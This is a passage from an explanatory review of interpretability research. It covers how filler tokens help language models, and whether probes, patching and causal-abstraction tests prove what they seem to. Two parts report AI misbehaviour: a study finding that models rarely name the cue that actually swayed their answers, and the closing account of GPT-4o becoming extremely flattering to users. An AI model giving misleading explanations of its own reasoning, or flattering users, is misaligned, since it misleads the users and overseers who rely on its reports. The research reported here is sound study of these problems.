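| System of equations (easier version) | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| One fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| A letter of an unnamed city or element | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
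| The same | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| The same | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well on the one-fact task. Scrambled numbers or letters helped about 10 points less.

They next measured attention on the one-fact task. Without filler, the position that produces DeepSeek V3's answer gave at most 15.8% of its attention to the question. With filler, this fell to 3–4% in the same layer, and 13–18% went to the filler. The filler positions gave 5–12% of their attention to the question, so information could travel from the question through the filler to the answer. But extra tokens always take some attention from the others, so this result alone does not show that the filler does anything useful.

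A logit lens gives an idea of what the dots contain. Consider the question "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The model has to recall 74 and 6 and add them. Over many such questions, the first number appeared most strongly at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. The dots seem to hold more than numbers. In one case, the strongest readouts included 93 and 5, the atomic numbers of neptunium and boron, along with "Neptune" and the Chinese character for boron.

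When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, its top two numerical readouts were the two numbers it needed to add in 55% of cases, compared with 34% when it got the sum right. The correct sum was among the top two in only 2% of wrong answers, compared with 22% of right ones. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model usually recalls both facts and then fails to add them. The presence of the two numbers is more informative than the absence of the sum, because a model that is about to give a wrong answer will naturally show less sign of the right one.

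The readouts also depend on the particular question. On the equations, the value of the intermediate variable (79 in the example about bec and cad) was among the top five numbers 95% of the time. In the readouts from a different question, that value was among the top five 1.3% of the time.

### Transplanting stored activations

Brauer and colleagues used a form of activation patching to test whether the answer depends on what the dots contain. Each layer stores some activations that later tokens can use. The researchers copied these activations from one question's filler into another's and changed nothing else.

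Suppose the model is adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died, which gives 128. The donor question adds 93 to the atomic number of silicon, which gives 107. If the answer depends on a fact stored in the dots, transplanting the donor's dots should push the model towards 107.

The transplant moved the model somewhat toward the donor's answer. Across 500 pairs of questions with 100 dots each, the donor's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place, but the model gave it in only 6.4% of cases. The transplant changed the model's answer in only 35% of the equation cases, usually to something other than the donor's answer.

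Such low rates have two possible explanations. The answer position can still read the original question, so the transplanted dots may be competing with a second source of information. Or the dots may contribute little to most answers.

Transplanting all the dots also can't show which dots hold which information. It copies everything that differs between the two runs, possibly including a finished answer, and would work equally well if the information were spread evenly over the dots. The logit lens results had suggested that each of the two facts in a sum has its own positions. To test this, the researchers used pairs of questions that shared one fact. For example, tungsten plus carbon might be paired with iron plus carbon, which makes 32. They first transplanted only the positions where the first number was the top numerical readout in more than 15% of correctly answered questions. Then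 they transplanted only the remaining positions, and repeated both steps for the second number.

| What they transplanted (DeepSeek V3, 50 dots) | Positions | Places the donor's answer rose | Model gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number differs: all filler | 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| Only where the first number appears | 12 | 65 | 4.4% |
| All other filler positions | 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
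| Second number differs: all filler | 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Only where the second number appears | 16 | 49 | 1.1% |
| All other filler positions | 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

This is a stronger test because the prediction could easily have failed. If the logit lens had picked up traces that the model never uses, the 12 positions should have done no better than any other 12. The other 41 positions serve as a control for the disturbance that any transplant causes, and they had little effect although there are more than three times as many of them. The experiment therefore supports both the content of the readouts and their location. (The researchers also tried stricter cut-offs than 15%, which selected fewer positions and gave a less clear separation.)

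The evidence for the mechanism does less to explain the gain, because the best of it comes from the task on which DeepSeek V3 gained only 3 points. The researchers also used only pairs in which the model answered both questions correctly, and it would probably have got many of those right without filler. On the equations, where the gain was 30 points, they transplanted the filler region only as a whole. They did not report accuracy when the dots keep their places but lose their content, as in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's test of latent tokens. If averaging the dots' content over many questions brought DeepSeek V3 down from 61% to about 31%, that would show that the gain depends on what the dots contain.

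Brauer and colleagues chose questions whose intermediate results are single numbers or names, because a logit lens can only show what the model's vocabulary can express. The dots might have a quite different function on questions without such steps.

### Do the tokens merely shift activations?

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, propose a mechanism in which the filler does no computation. They put a row of slashes between the general instructions and the mathematics question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 72.3% to 74.6% on MATH-500. DeepSeek-Math-7B improved from 7.8% to 12.3% on AIME 2024, but that test has 30 problems, so the gain is only one to two problems.

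Their explanation starts from the fact that a token's attention weights add up to 1. If the slashes take some of the attention, less is left for everything else. The slashes are nearly identical, so what they contribute is nearly constant. The output of the attention step becomes

new output = λ · old output + constant shift

where λ is the share of attention that remains for the original text. If the slashes take 20%, λ is 0.8. In the first layer, this change leaves fewer of the MLP's activations close to zero and makes more of them large. Shi and colleagues suggest that this strengthens the signals from digits and operators, which have unusually many activations near zero.

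The researchers tested the idea by removing the slashes and directly pushing some of the near-zero activations away from zero. This is a good test in principle, because it produces the proposed cause without the filler. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 72.4% to 73.4% on MATH-500, compared with 75.0% for the best row of slashes. However, that gain is only five of the 500 problems, and the method has adjustable settings that help only within certain ranges.

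The two accounts predict that filler should help in different places. Filler can shift the activations only of tokens that come after it, so slashes before a question can affect the question's tokens, but dots after it cannot. Shi and colleagues found a benefit only when the slashes came between the instructions and the question. Slashes at the end of the input reduced accuracy to zero because the models kept writing slashes. That failure doesn't show whether filler after a question can help. Brauer and colleagues avoided the problem by showing the model examples in which an answer follows the dots. Their gain appeared only with filler after the question, so shifted activations in the question's tokens can't explain it.

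A shift could still act on the answer position, which comes after the dots. But if the shift were the same for every question, swapping the dots of two questions should make no difference. The transplants show that swapping does make a difference in DeepSeek V3, so a constant shift can't be all that the dots contribute there, though it could account for part of the gain.

For at least one other model, something like a shift is the better explanation. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B on multiplication without worked examples in the prompt. Adding counting tokens as filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. The researchers then blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, including the question, and accuracy was still 60.7%. The model could not have used the blocked filler to work on the question, so this small gain must come from something else, perhaps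 from the extra filler redistributing attention or changing token positions.

The same model may use filler differently on another task, counting the variables in a piece of code. Lists of animals helped it much more than Fibonacci numbers did. A probe could read the right answer from the animal tokens 70% of the time at one layer, compared with 55% for the Fibonacci tokens and 56% with no filler. Baherwani and colleagues also patched activations from the animal tokens into a run with Fibonacci numbers, and doing this in the early layers recovered over 90% of the difference. But patching every filler position at the first layer is almost the same as swapping the words, so it should recover most of the difference anyway.

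Filler can change how a model responds without affecting its calculations. With animal names as filler, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to almost zero because the model wrote long texts instead of short answers.

The most useful missing experiment is to block attention from the dots to the question in DeepSeek V3 while the model solves the equations. Most of the 30-point gain should survive if the shift account is right and disappear if the computation account is right.

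### What nobody has explained

It isn't obvious why dots help so much with the equations. Each step in solving them depends on the one before, and dots cannot increase the number of steps the model can do in sequence. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers with or without filler, but with filler they were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Perhaps the dots give the model several chances to do the same short calculation, or help it find the right variables among the irrelevant ones. Their experiments do not distinguish these possibilities.

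The circuit is also unknown. Brauer and colleagues measured how much attention flows from the dots to the question and from the answer to the dots, but they did not determine which attention heads carry the information or whether a model uses the same heads when it writes out its reasoning.

It is also unclear how newer models gained the ability to use filler. Pfau and colleagues' small network needed to learn from written solutions that listed the sums of all the pairs. When they trained it on dots alone, it stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Solutions in which each step depended on the last did not teach it to use dots either. Pfau and colleagues predicted that large models would learn to use filler if ordinary text contained enough problems that split into parallel parts and enough examples of solving them that way, but nobody has shown that this happened.

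Size alone is not enough for a model to benefit from filler, since a Qwen 3 model with 480 billion parameters gained a little on the letter questions and nothing on addition. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning isn't necessary either, because DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 benefited without it. Part of the change since 2023 may come from the choice of tests, as Lanham and colleagues did not use problems like these. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to use filler, both with reinforcement learning and by fine-tuning it on examples, but neither method produced a benefit that persisted at test time.

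## How much tests on a model's internals can prove

In most of these cases, researchers disagreed about whether a probe, an ablation or a patch had shown what it seemed to show. Other researchers have studied these tests, often by running them on networks whose mechanisms they already knew. All the common kinds of test can indicate a mechanism that isn't there.

### Finding a mechanism where there is none

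A probe can learn the task by itself. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect carries from activations that record only the two units digits. A large enough probe can learn from its labelled examples which pairs of digits add up to ten or more. It will then detect carries almost perfectly, although the network never computed them. Hewitt and Liang's (2019) random-label control is meant to detect this problem.

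Testing a probe on random labels doesn't show whether the network had to learn anything for the probe to succeed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this problem with a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested a very large number of locations without correcting for how many there were. If 10,000 locations contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing the test, about 500 will pass.

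*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats this with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its parameters with random numbers. When the random network processed 300 film reviews, some of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations. It doesn't help when an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

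A random network can pass such tests because it still carries information about its input. Each word enters as a different vector, and random layers scramble these vectors without erasing the differences. A probe can therefore learn to associate the scrambled vector for "awful" with negative reviews.

The remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and see how often they do as well as the trained one. With *B* random copies,

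*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

If the probe scores 84% on the trained network and 3 of 100 random copies score at least that high, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get *p* below 0.05 if none of them scores that high.

For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT had clearly beaten guessing, but none reliably beat probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also tested whether a probe could read the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model, Pythia-160M. The baseline for this test kept the learned word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and the random layers reduced this to about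 38% by the end. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the last layers. So the model adds to what its word vectors contain about geography, but by much less than the probe's full score suggests.

A probe's baseline tests different things depending on which trained weights it keeps. Randomising all the weights tests whether training contributed anything to the probe's result, while keeping the word vectors and randomising the rest tests whether training the later layers did. Neither baseline shows that the network *uses* what the probe finds.

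### One network, many explanations

Even when a trained network's behavior is clear, several explanations may fit it equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also gives the example of a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The output therefore always equals X.

Suppose a researcher looks for a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking that the output stays right. Three circuits pass: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest leaves A and B tied, and because A and B play the same role in the network, the researcher has no reason to choose one over the other. The researcher needs a different intervention to decide. When the researcher forces one unit to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1.

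| Proposed circuit | Gives the normal outputs | Right when A is forced to 1 | Right when B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| B alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the third circuit predicts every result. We could easily pick the right interventions here because we knew how the network was built. In a large network, redundant routes may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish them.

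Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and combining the results.

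The team first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. For each part, they listed every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, and found 536 on average. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

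These totals count the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations, so they don't mean that the network could be running tens of thousands of different algorithms. But even the search with interventions could not distinguish between two algorithms. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one reading.

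Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, up to about four. Large language models do many tasks at once, so tiny networks with a single task may exaggerate the problem of competing explanations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one, because several were equally simple.

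One reply is that science often doesn't need a unique explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If two accounts of a network predict its behaviour equally well, an engineer can use either. But the choice matters to someone who wants to know whether a gain came from a new algorithm, because the algorithm may have changed during training under one account and not under the other.

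### When the map does the work

Researchers often use a framework called causal abstraction to test whether a network implements an algorithm. They look for a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Then they use this map to patch one variable at a time and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would. The share of answers that match the algorithm's is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

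Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test means very little if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it. The two main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output. Such a map can identify the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm's calculation itself, much as an oversized probe does, and select activations that produce the required answer.

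In practice, the network didn't even need to be able to do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which, say, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". They tested an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. With a complicated map, the algorithm matched language models perfectly, including untrained ones with random parameters.

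Allowing only simple maps makes the results look much more sensible, but a researcher who does this may miss a real mechanism. With linear maps, the algorithm came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the match improved during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues admitted that they could not formally justify preferring linear maps, though, and there is good evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways.

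Another reply is to test the map on new cases. When the training and test sentences used different names, the complicated maps failed, which suggests that they had memorised facts about particular names. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the problem to an old one in philosophy. Early theories held that a physical system runs a program if its states can be mapped onto the program's states, and critics objected that almost anything would then run almost any program. Geiger and colleagues accept that the choice of permitted maps matters a great deal, and argue that the best way to approach it is through generalisation and prediction.

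A year later, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps aren't safe either. In its example, a model correctly makes verbs agree with their subjects. It produces a plural verb when an internal value, the plural signal, is above zero. The model also has a neuron that records the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and nothing else in the model uses this neuron. Both subjects are singular, so the plural signal is −0.5 for each.

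Now a researcher patches the *sum* of the two numbers, which is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman". The patch adds 1 to each number to raise the man's sum to 0.5. The plural signal rises to 0.5, and the model writes "the man are". The patch has connected two things that the model keeps separate, so the result wrongly suggests that the model uses plural verbs for women.

The same thing can happen with a plausible mechanism. Sutter and colleagues trained a linear map to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. Patching through this map could remove the carry from 27 + 64, so that the model answered 81 instead of 91. An error that specific would be good evidence if someone had named the carry neurons in advance, but here the map had been trained to produce it.

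When the team removed the two dimensions that the map used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with no change when they removed two random dimensions. Accuracy therefore barely depended on the supposed carry variable, although other parts of the model may have made up for its loss. The team also plotted how the output changed across those two dimensions. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions could coincide for subject-verb agreement, a feature that the model does use.

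Researchers had already argued about a narrower version of this problem. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, and called the resulting explanation an illusion. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that a real representation may also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so this alone doesn't make an explanation false. They added that such an explanation can still help people predict and control a model.

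### What ablation and patching leave open

Because networks have backup routes, an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that the disabled part does nothing. In the network with units A and B, disabling either one alone changes nothing. Disabling several parts at once helps, but the number of combinations grows too fast to try them all.

The opposite error is to mistake general damage for a specific effect. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether models base their explanations of an answer on its real cause. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert favoured a wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet three of the four models tested named the cue as the reason in at most 1.8% of their explanations. Because a model might still use the cue internally without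 mentioning it, Eftekharizadeh also examined the models' internals.

In one model, a probe-like direction almost perfectly predicted which option the cue had named. Editing the activations along this direction changed the model's next-word probabilities at the start of the explanation more than editing along a random direction with similar geometry did. But when Eftekharizadeh fitted another direction in the same way to scrambled cue labels, it produced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the cue named.

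Eftekharizadeh proposes a separate control for each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of an effect | They matter for any fluent text | Components of the same type, layer and general importance |
| Patching changes the output | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue, or with neutral text |
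| A direction predicts a variable, and editing along it changes the output | The information is present but unused | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

The study of the Anchor-Adapter circuit, for example, lacked a control of the first kind for its main model.

A fourth model passed one of these tests, but the real and control edits differed in size, and changing the cue also changed whether the cue agreed with the model's answer. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass together with both problems instead of tightening the standard afterwards. The failures don't show that models ignore the cue when they explain themselves, since the cue could act through a route that nobody tested.

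Interventions can also put a network into an abnormal state, as the zeros did in the chess study. Using activations from a real run is safer, but combining them with the rest of another run can still create a state the network would never reach on its own. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that measuring a patch by probabilities instead of logits can also change which components appear most important.

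### Proposed standards

Some proposed remedies are rules for individual experiments. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer for each intervention before seeing whether the intervention worked, fixed the decision rules in advance, and ran each method on the final test data only once. If a researcher instead tries every layer and reports the best one, the reported result is partly due to luck.

Lin and Liu want papers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Their 2026 paper, *Position*, separates measuring what changed after an intervention from explaining why the change points to one mechanism. Researchers often merge the two. For instance, a causal claim based on activation patching depends on the assumption that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel route. A large effect can't confirm this assumption, because such a route could have produced the effect.

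They asked whether published work states such assumptions. One coder examined ten papers in detail. None had a section on the assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Eight relied at least partly on a score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's outputs, where they needed an argument about assumptions. The other two were about the failures of these methods.

The larger audit, of 30 papers, is weaker evidence than its main finding suggests. Lin and Liu report that none of the papers had a dedicated section on assumptions, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which would hardly ever show such a section. Between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how the team resolved disagreements between its two coders. The coders agreed only modestly, and Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves. The audit makes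 it plausible that unstated assumptions are common, but it can't show how common.

*Position* asks authors to declare whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what follows if the assumptions fail. Lin and Liu anticipate the objection that authors will paste in a standard paragraph, and answer that reviewers would have to tell real tests from empty ones. The objection is fair, since a list of assumptions is easy to write, and the request for a test is the most useful part of the proposal.

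Lan and colleagues think individual papers are the wrong place to solve the problem. Their main example is the dispute over permutations, which peer review did not prevent. They propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. They cite precedents such as MIAME, a reporting standard for one kind of genetics experiment. But they have no evidence yet that the platform would attract enough reviewers or catch errors sooner, and they warn that passing a checklist can create false confidence.

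Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as giving causal, falsifiable explanations of a model. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. A lookup table of sums could be behaviourally faithful to a network that adds numbers but completely wrong about the network's intermediate steps.

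Matching a model's internals is a better target than matching its outputs, but more than one explanation may fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every model has one ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure. Méloux and colleagues counted only readings that agreed with the activations inside each circuit, and still found hundreds. If several explanations survive every available test, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

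### Following a mechanism through training

Looking at how a mechanism developed can help narrow the choice. *Position*, by Biderman and colleagues, argues that most research on circuits examines a single finished model, so it can describe what the model does without explaining why the model came to do it. A circuit found in one model may be missing from another trained with a different random seed. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into supposedly meaningful features, can find different features in the same model when they start from different random values.

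Biderman and colleagues set three increasingly demanding goals: predicting a property of a model before training ends, changing training while it is under way, and designing training to produce the property from the start. They compare the first goal to a prediction Darwin made in 1862. After seeing an orchid whose nectar lay at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 cm long, he concluded that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

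Studies of training have an advantage in explaining gains because earlier copies of the same model provide a baseline. They also allow experiments that can't be done on a finished model. For example, Şahin and colleagues trained without an incentive to copy, and Varma and colleagues tested ungrokking.

This approach is limited because timing alone can't establish a cause, as we saw with induction heads, and retraining a large model with one change is expensive. Predicting a result doesn't explain it either, as Biderman and colleagues acknowledge. For example, developers can forecast a large model's loss quite accurately by fitting a curve to the losses of smaller ones, without knowing anything about its circuits.

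### Useful before it is proved

Some researchers think these standards are too demanding for a young field. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that interpretability has already improved models. Potts's best example is that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, such as H3 and BASED. State space models are alternatives to the transformer that update a compact memory as they process a text, which makes it harder for them to copy an exact earlier word.

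Designers learned what another architecture needed from the part of the original account of induction heads that dealt with copying, even though the account was only partly right. Waiting for researchers to settle the larger claim would have needlessly delayed the improvement.

But an improvement doesn't prove the explanation that led to it, as batch normalization shows. Even a false explanation can let someone control a model, as the supposed carry variable in Llama did.

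Potts also concedes that, as of August 2025, interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users that year, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the model's instructions. As far as Potts knew, nobody had found a circuit for the flattery.
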